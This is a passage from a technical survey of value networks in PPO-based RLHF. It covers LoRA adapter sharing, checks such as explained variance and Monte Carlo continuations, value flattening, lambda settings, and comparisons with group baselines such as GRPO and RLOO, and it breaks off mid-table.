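Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces memory by training only a small addition, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. It freezes the matrix $W$ and uses $W + PQ$ instead, where $P$ has few columns and $Q$ has few rows. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If $P$ has 16 columns and $Q$ has 16 rows, they have 131,072 weights together, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, the adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model need about 1 GB, including gradients and optimizer state.

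Because the base weights never change, one copy can serve several roles. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) noted that switching off the policy's adapter gives the reference policy, and switching off the value network's adapter gives the reward model if the value network started as a copy of it. Two base models then cover all four roles, which saved about 20% of the memory with no loss of performance.

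Their Hydra-PPO goes further by using one base model. Before PPO, the researchers train a single transformer with both an unembedding layer and a reward head. The training loss is the SFT loss plus 0.1 times the reward model's loss, which requires comparison data for both tasks. During PPO, one adapter turns the base into the policy and another turns it into the value network. A variant uses one adapter for both. The memory and time figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on an 80 GB GPU. The win rates are averages over several datasets, and GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those of the other methods.

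| Layout | Batch size | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per response | Win rate, 7 billion | Win rate, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four base models, two adapters | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| One base model, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| One base model, one adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

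The researchers used the freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per response by 65% but left total memory use almost unchanged. One base model with two adapters did better than four models at 7 billion parameters but worse at 1.3 billion. The researchers suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to combine the language and reward tasks. They didn't run PPO on all the weights because of its cost, so the experiments don't show how much the adapters themselves reduce quality.

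The single-adapter variant is the closest test of sharing weights when the reward is learned since Stiennon and colleagues' comparison. It had a lower average win rate than the ordinary SFT model at both sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the shortfall came from two of the four datasets, and on one of them the policy learned to repeat its answers. SAPO avoided this kind of failure with small targets and only two value readings per turn, but nobody has shown that the same precautions are enough for a reward learned from people. Until someone does, giving the value network its own trainable weights, even just a second adapter, is the safer choice in RLHF.

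Current software mostly keeps the networks separate. Liang, Tang and colleagues describe the standard arrangement as a policy and a value network built from the same model. Hugging Face's PPO trainer takes the policy, reference policy, reward model and value network as separate inputs, and verl configures the policy and the value network separately. Both tools can switch off the policy's adapter to get the reference log-probabilities. verl can also move a network to the computer's main memory while other networks are running, which frees GPU memory but adds transfer time.

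The table below gives the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model, counting 1 GB per adapter.

| Layout | Networks held | Memory | Known effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | Four full-size | 252 GB | Standard for comparison |
| Shared policy and value network, both losses update all weights | Three full-size | 140 GB | Lower reward in summarization with a learned reward; equal to PPO on multi-turn tasks with scaled targets |
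| Shared, value loss trains only the head | Three full-size | 140 GB | About equal to separate networks on control tasks |
| One small value network (1.7 billion) | Three full-size, one small | 167 GB | On checked math, could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion one |
| Two small value networks (1.7 billion each) | Three full-size, two small | 194 GB | Better than PPO on checked math, partly because of other changes |
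| Adapters, separate base models | Four base models, two adapters | 58 GB | Better than SFT on average; not compared with full training |
| Adapters, switched off for the frozen roles | Two base models, two adapters | 30 GB | Same as with four base models |
| Adapters, one base model | One base model, two adapters | 16 GB | Better than four base models at 7 billion parameters, worse at 1.3 billion |
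| One adapter for policy and value network | One base model, one adapter | 15 GB | Worse than SFT on average |

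## Checking what the value network has learned, and correcting it

PPO can improve a policy even when the value network has learned little more than the average score for each prompt, so a rising reward doesn't prove that the value network works. Developers can measure how much of the variation in returns the network predicts and whether it ranks good responses above bad ones. They can also compare its predictions partway through a response with the returns from new continuations sampled from the same point. Nearly all the evidence on these checks, and on fixes for the faults they reveal, comes from math and other tasks where a checker can verify the answer.

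### How much of the return the network explains

The cheapest check is explained variance, which Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, define as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}.$$

A network that predicts the same number everywhere has an explained variance of 0, and one whose errors vary more than the outcomes has a negative explained variance. Suppose four responses have outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the network predicted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The errors have a variance of 0.10 and the outcomes a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 0.6. Adding 0.3 to every prediction would leave it at 0.6, because a constant error doesn't change the variance, so the average error needs to be logged separately.

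Even a perfect network usually has an explained variance below 1, because the outcome depends on tokens that the policy hasn't written yet. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The correct predictions at the prompt then have a variance of 0.09, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance there can be at most 0.36. A value of 0.36 would be poor near the end of a response, so it helps to compute explained variance separately for early and late positions.

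A value network does harm when its explained variance is negative. When $\lambda$ is 1, the advantage is the return minus the prediction, so negative explained variance means that the advantages vary more than the returns do. *EVPO* (2026) proves that zero is the exact boundary between helping and harming, and uses the batch's mean return as the baseline whenever the measured explained variance is below zero. The proof concerns all possible responses, but the program has only one batch, so it can choose the wrong baseline when the measurement is near zero.

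The formula needs observed returns because, when $\lambda$ is below 1, the training target contains the network's own earlier predictions, which are easy to match even if they are wrong. At a $\lambda$ of 0.99, the final score has a weight of 0.00004 in the target for the first token of a 1,000-token response. Qi and colleagues found that explained variance against such targets quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable.

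A learned reward can also make explained variance misleading, because each prompt has its own offset. In an earlier example, the responses to one prompt scored 4.4 and 3.6, and the responses to another scored −3.6 and −4.4. A network that predicted 4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second would have an explained variance of 0.99 without distinguishing the better response to either prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the returns and the predictions gives a fairer figure of zero.

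### Whether it ranks good responses above bad ones

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) averages the value network's predictions over each response, then calculates the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct responses average 0.8 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones average 0.6 and 0.3, the correct response has the higher average in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Random guessing would score 0.5.

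This measure can also look good when the network only separates easy prompts from hard ones. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. With a learned reward, they can count how often the response with the higher score also has the higher average prediction.

During ordinary PPO, this ranking score rose, meaning the network got better at separating good responses from bad ones. But the share of the variation in its predictions that occurred within responses fell. PPO needs the changes in prediction from token to token to divide credit among a response's tokens, and neither check above measures whether those changes are correct.

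### Fresh continuations from one prefix

To measure the true value of an unfinished response, developers can have the current policy complete it many times and average the results. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success probability of $p$, this Monte Carlo estimate from $K$ continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $K = 128$, the standard error is 0.044. Li and colleagues took 64 responses, stopped each at 19 points, and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every point. This takes at least 155,648 continuations per evaluation, while one of their training batches has 512 responses. The check is therefore practical for a few checkpoints, but not for every update.

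*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test value networks on math problems, with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The networks often misjudged the value of partial solutions, and they ranked possible next steps barely better than chance. Careless tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had first searched extensively for good PPO settings.

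Their own method, VinePPO, discards the value network and uses fresh continuations during training:

1. Divide each response into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, sample several continuations from the current policy and average their rewards.
3. Subtract the estimate before a step from the estimate after it, and give the difference to every token in the step as its advantage.

If three of eight continuations succeed before a step and seven of eight succeed after it, the step's advantage is 0.5. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy. The resulting gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per estimate, but it can be noisy. With eight continuations, the standard error is up to 0.18 for each estimate and up to 0.25 for the difference between two. Most steps in Kazemnejad and colleagues' data changed the chance of success little or not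 at all, so noise could easily hide their effects in a single response.

VinePPO nevertheless reached higher accuracy than PPO on competition problems and grade-school word problems. Its iterations were generally slower, but it passed the other methods' best accuracy after fewer updates and in as little as a third of the total time. It also had higher accuracy on test problems at the same training accuracy.

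The number of extra tokens needed rises steeply with response length. If every continuation ends where the original response did, a 1,000-token response with ten equal steps and eight continuations per step needs 44,000 extra tokens, and a 2,000-token response with twenty steps needs 168,000. A value network makes its predictions in one pass, so it could save much of this computation on long responses if its errors were smaller.

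### Predictions that stay flat

Li and colleagues compared Monte Carlo estimates of the success rate with PPO's value predictions for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on math. The estimates often jumped between nearby points in a solution, while the predictions hardly changed. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It appeared throughout training, in both correct and incorrect responses.

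Wang and colleagues give an example in which the policy followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation's only solution was $x = 0$. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value network's prediction rose by 0.036. Further training didn't help. Across their tests, the network predicted the direction of change correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

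Flattening also occurs outside language. Li and colleagues trained a value network on FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They could compare its prediction for each cell with the true value. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

Part of their explanation lies in the squared-error loss. With one final reward and a $\lambda$ of 1, every position in a response has the same target $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the response's $n$ positions, then

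$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

Suppose the value network predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 during a correct response, for which the target is 1. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. If all three predictions were 0.5, their average, the loss would be 0.25. The other 0.06 comes from the variation among the predictions. For any single response, moving the predictions closer to their average always lowers the loss.

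This doesn't make the true value constant. The same prefix can lead to success or failure, and its value is the average over both. Suppose a prompt has a success probability of 0.5, and the first token moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The table gives the expected loss over these two positions for correct predictions and for flat ones.

| Predictions | Error of the mean | Penalty on variation | Total loss |
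|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.205 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The variation in the correct predictions adds a penalty to the loss, but it also brings them closer to the likely outcomes, which lowers the loss by more than the penalty raises it. Over enough responses, the loss is still lowest at the true values. The decomposition alone therefore can't explain flattening, and the rest of the explanation must lie in how the network learns from limited data.

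Li and colleagues found that neighboring positions have similar hidden vectors and produce similar gradients, as expected when their texts differ by only one token. A long response therefore gives the network thousands of nearly identical updates toward the same outcome, but far less information about how values differ between positions.

To correct this, they train the value network at only a few positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get another position at 95%. PPO still uses the network's predictions at every token. After they subtracted each response's average, the squared error against Monte Carlo estimates was 36% lower at the 30% point, 11% lower at the 60% point and 21% lower at the 90% point. The network was trained at these positions, so the figures don't show how much its predictions improved between them.

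The policies improved too. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks and six tests of general reasoning.

| Policy | Math, PPO | Math, sparse training | General reasoning, PPO | General reasoning, sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 50.5% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

The gain was much smaller for the larger model. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, four or eight positions also worked well, but most of the benefit disappeared with 16 or 64. Three random positions gave 36.6% on math, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the placement of the positions matters as well as their number. The extra position at 95% raised math accuracy by 1.5 points and cut the repetition rate from 18.3% to 1.1%, perhaps because the network otherwise gets no training near the end of a long response.

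### Two faults in long responses

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on long math solutions using two common RLHF settings, a value network copied from a reward model and a $\lambda$ of 0.95. Accuracy fell soon after training began, and the responses became much shorter. The checker did not favor short answers, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens.

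The copied weights caused this pattern because the value network's first predictions tend to rise toward the end of a response, and PPO credits each rise to the latest token. If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, then, leaving out the final reward, these rises add about 0.20 to the advantage of a token far from the end but only 0.08 to that of a token ten places from the end. Yuan and colleagues conclude that favoring early tokens this way makes the policy write shorter responses. Value pretraining removes the false rise before the policy starts to change.

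Pretraining may matter less in other setups. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it when they trained on 1,460 problems that the initial model could already solve, though they used it in their larger experiments.

The second fault is that the final reward has little effect on the value network's targets for early tokens. At a $\lambda$ of 0.95, its weight in the target is 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and practically zero at 1,000, so the fault matters far more here than in a 53-token summary.

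Yuan and colleagues therefore use a $\lambda$ of 1 for the value network's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Together with value pretraining, this raised the score on problems from the AIME, a US high-school math competition, from 5.6 to 49.0. They argue that training the value network with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy's gradient. This is true only of the prediction before each token, because the later predictions that a $\lambda$ of 0.95 brings into the advantage can add bias.

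*VAPO* makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response's length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of length. The table compares this formula, using $\alpha = 0.5$, to a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95.

| Response length | λ from the formula | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Weight with λ fixed at 0.95 |
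|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.96 | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.998 | 0.135 | 6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.9998 | 0.135 | 2 × 10<sup>−223</sup> |

For a 50-token summary, the formula gives almost the same setting that RLHF projects already use. It makes a large difference only for long responses.

*VAPO* combines this formula with six other techniques, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the formula contributes. Qi and colleagues tested the formula separately in their small experiment. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME declined after an early peak. A $\lambda$ of 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The formula with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gave the best compromise.

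Other results suggest that the exact choice of $\lambda$ matters little once the final reward has enough weight. On simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the score with a $\lambda$ of 1 was within 0.004 of the score with the formula and an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 at the first step. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that a $\lambda$ of 1 worked best for its policies on math.

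### Other ways to produce a value

An ordinary scalar head can output any number, including a success probability above 1. Qi and colleagues saw such predictions in their small experiment, along with unstable training. They passed the head's output $z$ through a bounded function:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right).$$

When rewards range from 0 to 1, an output of 0 gives a value of 0.5 and an output of 1 gives 0.75. Bounding the value this way stabilized training in the small experiment. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on new problems.

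*Start Classifying* instead treats value prediction as classification. The range of possible values is divided into 101 intervals, and the network predicts a probability for each. The value PPO uses is the average of the interval centers, weighted by these probabilities. If the network put probability 0.3 near 0, 0.2 near 0.5 and 0.5 near 1, the value would be about 0.6. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the return, so intervals close to the one containing the return also receive some probability.

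This smoothing seems important. When the target put all its probability on one interval, average math accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary PPO. A network with only two classes, success and failure, did no better. The smoothed version also estimated the probability of success more accurately, especially for unfinished solutions that were likely to fail, where the ordinary network overestimated it.

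Wang and colleagues designed their value network, TPPO, to predict changes. They start from Bayes' rule. With a pass-or-fail reward, each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. In logarithms,

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

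Suppose the value is 0.5, so the odds of success are 1. A token three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. If the next token is half as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds drop to 1.5 and the value to 0.6. TPPO's network outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function. It trains on the same final outcomes as ordinary PPO and needs no extra continuations.

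With a fixed policy, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary value network trained with the same loss. Both rates are close to chance, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Yet the trained policies gained 7 to 8 points on math. The improvement in predicting direction seems too small to explain this gain alone, so better estimates of the values may also have contributed.

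The value network in *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reasons in words. It reads the problem, an unfinished solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. It then writes an analysis and gives an integer from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The researchers first trained the network on analyses written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to make its scores match observed returns. GPT-5 itself predicted values poorly when it was given too little information about the policy, since one model may be able to finish a solution that another can't.

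One paper argues that a single pass through a transformer can't do enough step-by-step computation to predict some values. To test this, the researchers trained ordinary value networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same fixed policy, ten times for each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied considerably with the random seed. Networks that reasoned in words improved more with size and varied less.

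This result could be compatible with *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, despite seeming to conflict with its finding that larger value networks led to better policies. That experiment measured the accuracy of policies during full PPO runs, while Shan and colleagues measured prediction error for a policy that never changed. A larger network could be better at following a changing policy without being better at predicting a fixed one. The written analysis also requires extra computation, because the value network has to generate text for every segment of every response.

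### Giving the value network a hidden answer

Developers discard the value network after training, so it can use information that the policy won't have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give the condition under which this adds no bias. Let $z_t$ be the hidden information. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it must be independent of the token the policy is about to choose:

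$$z_t \perp a_t \mid s_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t, z_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = 0.$$

The earlier proof for baselines then still applies, because the prediction doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. A reference answer and a grading rubric both meet the condition. Other responses to the same prompt meet it too, even with their scores included, because the policy sampled them independently.

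The value network's input can't include the rest of the current response or its score. If the network received the final score, it could predict every return exactly, so all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

As with an ordinary value network, all bias disappears only when $\lambda$ is 1. Venkatraman and colleagues used this setting to train a 4-billion-parameter policy in four experiments. In two of them, on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, the value network received the correct answer. In the third, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, it received three other responses and their rewards. In the fourth, on Sudoku, the hidden information was the solved grid. The extra input led to higher rewards than an ordinary value network in all four. Sudoku showed the largest gain, probably because an ordinary value network would have to solve much of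 the puzzle to determine whether a move was right.

They also propose TETHER, a method to limit the damage from a poor value network. Its baseline is a weighted average of the network's prediction and the mean score of the other responses to the prompt, with weights that minimize the error in predicting returns. If the prediction is 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the network's weight is 0.25, the baseline is 0.6.

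Giving the value network hidden answers can also speed up overfitting. When Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer in their small experiment, explained variance rose and the training reward increased faster. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME also rose faster at first, but it peaked and declined earlier.

The table compares the four designs. The gains come from different benchmarks and different versions of PPO, so they don't rank the designs.

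| Design | How it produces a value | What it needs from the task | Gain over PPO with an ordinary value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes (*Start Classifying*) | Averages over 101 intervals | A known range of returns | 2.9 points on math with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.9 with Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Value changes (Wang and colleagues) | Adds up changes in log-odds | A pass-or-fail reward | 7.0 points on math with Qwen3-4B-Base, 8.4 with Qwen3-8B-Base |
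| Written reasoning (Shan and colleagues) | Writes an analysis, then a score from 0 to 10 | A chance of success to estimate | Higher math accuracy later in training |
| Hidden information (Venkatraman and colleagues) | Predicts from extra input | An answer or other scored responses | Higher reward in all four experiments |

### Applying this to a reward learned from people

None of the experiments in this section used a reward model trained on human comparisons. Qi and colleagues came closest with a test that rewarded responses based on written rubrics, and their recipe improved learning there too. For RLHF itself, the most direct evidence is still Zheng and colleagues' finding that value pretraining made PPO more stable.

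Several of the designs need changes to work with a learned reward. The bounded function and the 101 intervals both require a fixed range, which a reward model's scores don't have. Developers could choose a range from the SFT model's scores, but the policy's scores may go beyond it. In the Reddit example from Huang and colleagues, the PPO policy's summary scored 6.3 points higher than the SFT model's. TPPO's formula applies only to success or failure, so it would need a different derivation for graded scores. Training at a few positions and using separate settings of $\lambda$ don't depend on the reward's range.

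Monte Carlo checks work with any reward, as long as each continuation's return includes the KL penalties on its new tokens. They take much less compute when responses are short. Testing five prefixes from each of 20 summaries, with 64 continuations per prefix, takes 6,400 continuations of at most 53 tokens, or about 13 batches of 512. If the returns from a prefix have a standard deviation of 1.9, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.24, which is precise enough to detect a one-point jump within a summary and check whether the value network's predictions follow it.

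## Deciding whether to keep the value network

Many developers now train language models without a value network and use a group baseline instead. They no longer have to train a model that is often as large as the policy, but every token in a response gets the same advantage. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how many responses go into each update, how long they are, and how much compute it takes to generate them.

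### How a group replaces the value network

Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt, and they receive rewards of 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4, so each token in the first response gets an advantage of 0.6. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.394 here. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other three.

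| Response | Reward | Minus the group mean (Dr. GRPO) | Also divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | Minus the mean of the others (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.02 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.76 | −0.4 |

With $G$ responses in the group and a mean reward of $\bar r$, RLOO's advantage is a fixed multiple of the plain one:

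$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the tokens the policy chose. Wei and colleagues show that this does little harm, because the expected gradient keeps its direction and only shrinks, to three quarters of its length when the group has four responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Rewards of 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.002 would give the same GRPO advantages as the rewards in the table, even though they hardly differ. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of up to 16, a group with mixed outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so the division multiplies its advantages by at most about four. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, on balancing a simulated pendulum, the 95th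 percentile of the groups' standard deviations reached 657 times the 5th, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. Reward models also give continuous scores, so in RLHF it is safer to omit the division, or at least to log how much the standard deviations vary.

Group baselines also suit learned rewards because they cancel any offset that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt. If the offset for this prompt were 5 points higher, the rewards would be 6.0, 5.0, 5.5 and 5.1 and the mean would be 5.4, so every advantage in the table would stay the same. A value network has to learn that offset from experience. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, similarly argues that GRPO's comparisons between responses to the same question match the comparisons used to train reward models.

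A small group of responses gives a fairly good baseline. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, subtracting the exact average reward leaves advantages with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the mean reward of the other responses in a group of $G$ leaves a variance of $\sigma^2 G/(G-1)$, which is twice as much for a pair, a third more for a group of four, and 7% more for a group of 16. Late in a response, when the text so far makes the outcome fairly clear, an accurate value network can do better than a group of any size.

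When all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all the responses in a group of 16 will be correct 44% of the time. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, but the small differences between its scores for equally good responses may be only noise.

### Why researchers dropped it

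PPO became popular on tasks where policies start from random weights and gradient estimates are very noisy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that noise is a much smaller problem in RLHF because the policy starts as a fine-tuned language model. After the first token of a response, one such model, based on Llama, put about 60% of its probability on the single most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. In their view, it isn't worth accepting errors from a value network to reduce noise that is already low.

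The measurement is only indirect evidence. A policy that assigns 60% probability to its most likely token at each of 50 steps has a probability of about 10<sup>−11</sup> of generating the most likely token every time, so its responses can still vary widely in wording and reward.

Their training runs test the argument more directly, using reward models trained on human comparisons. In PPO runs on dialogue, the reward rose steadily as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the value network serves only as a baseline. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

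They then compared several algorithms on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to one from the dataset. "Plain policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 and no clipping, so it still has a value network. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and uses a moving average of all past rewards as its baseline.

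| Method | Value network? | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The most informative comparison for judging the value network is between the plain policy gradient and REINFORCE. REINFORCE replaced the value network with a single running average, the same for every prompt, and did slightly better in all three columns. RLOO did better still, but its extra responses per prompt seem to have given it more generated text to learn from at each step.

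PPO's result with Llama is probably not a fair measure of the method. The PPO model's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Yuan and colleagues later found that PPO shortened math solutions when the value network was badly initialized, and something similar may have happened here. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't use human judges or study over-optimization. Their results support dropping the value network for short responses, but a better value network would probably narrow the 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO.

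*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO the same month, for math. The paper says it omits the value network because the network takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. They set the KL coefficient to 0.04 and made one policy update per batch. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems. These gains are measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so they show that GRPO works but don't show whether it beats PPO.

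*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made GRPO famous, reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on competition math with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs. Yuan and colleagues found this setting harmful in long solutions, so the result is more a reason to avoid the default than to drop the value network. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that PPO discourages long responses, because it subtracts a KL penalty at every token and the penalties add up. A program can avoid this and still keep the value network by moving the penalty or dropping it.

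### What a group baseline gives up

A group baseline can't tell good steps from bad ones within a response. Shan and colleagues used the average reward of eight responses to predict the value of every unfinished solution to a problem, and the predictions were poor approximations of the true values. In their training runs on math problems with a checker, the methods with a value network learned more from the same number of samples than the methods without one.

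Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reply in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. In a transformer, later positions draw on the hidden vectors of earlier ones, so the loss at later tokens also contributes to the policy's gradient at earlier positions. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this gradient signal approximates the gradient of the value function, and that the approximation is better when the policy is more certain of its next token.

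This may help explain why GRPO works as well as it does, but it doesn't restore the missing information. GRPO multiplies the loss at every later token by the same advantage. If a solution fails because of its last step, the signal that reaches the earlier positions is still based on a negative advantage for the whole solution, and only other samples can provide evidence that the early steps were sound.

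A value network also lets the program sample just one response per prompt. A batch of 512 responses can then cover 512 prompts, whereas sampling 16 responses per prompt would cover only 32. This matters most when each response takes a lot of computation or other resources. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with agents that run commands on a computer, generating text took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. Such tasks can also require sandboxes, calls to outside tools and other models as judges.

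Interest in value networks has revived for these reasons. Wei and colleagues list several recent methods that use a value network and have strong reported results compared with GRPO, including *VAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 open project by Hu and colleagues. They also point out that such comparisons usually cover a narrow set of tasks at a single batch size. *VAPO*, for example, used 512 responses per update.

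### Bias, noise and batch size

Wei and colleagues argue that the batch size largely determines which method is better. Adam-style optimizers mostly ignore the length of the gradient, so they look only at its direction. Each method has two relevant properties. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, and it equals 1 when the average points exactly the right way. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $B$ responses in a batch, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

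$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. When PPO relies on later value predictions, errors in those predictions lower its alignment, but its noise scale is usually smaller than GRPO's.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400.

| Responses per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
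|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

PPO's gradient is better than GRPO's for batches of fewer than 433 responses and worse for larger ones. If both noise scales were ten times larger, the threshold would be 4,330 responses.

Longer tasks tend to have larger noise scales. For a total reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues proved that the variance of a simple policy gradient is at most proportional to the number of actions. They measured the noise scale on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. The formula for the expected cosine fitted the measurements with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum.

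### PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs

They then trained policies with PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. The two methods used the same policy loss but computed advantages differently. For math, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 problems, with solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. For terminal tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete tasks with computer commands, in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Both the math and terminal tasks used a checker.

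The PPO runs used *VAPO*'s formula for $\lambda$. A larger $\alpha$ in this formula makes the advantages depend more on the final reward and less on the value network's later predictions. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the final reward has almost no weight in the advantage of a long response's first token. The table shows average scores, in percent, on five math tests and two terminal tests.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
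|---|---|---|---|---|---|
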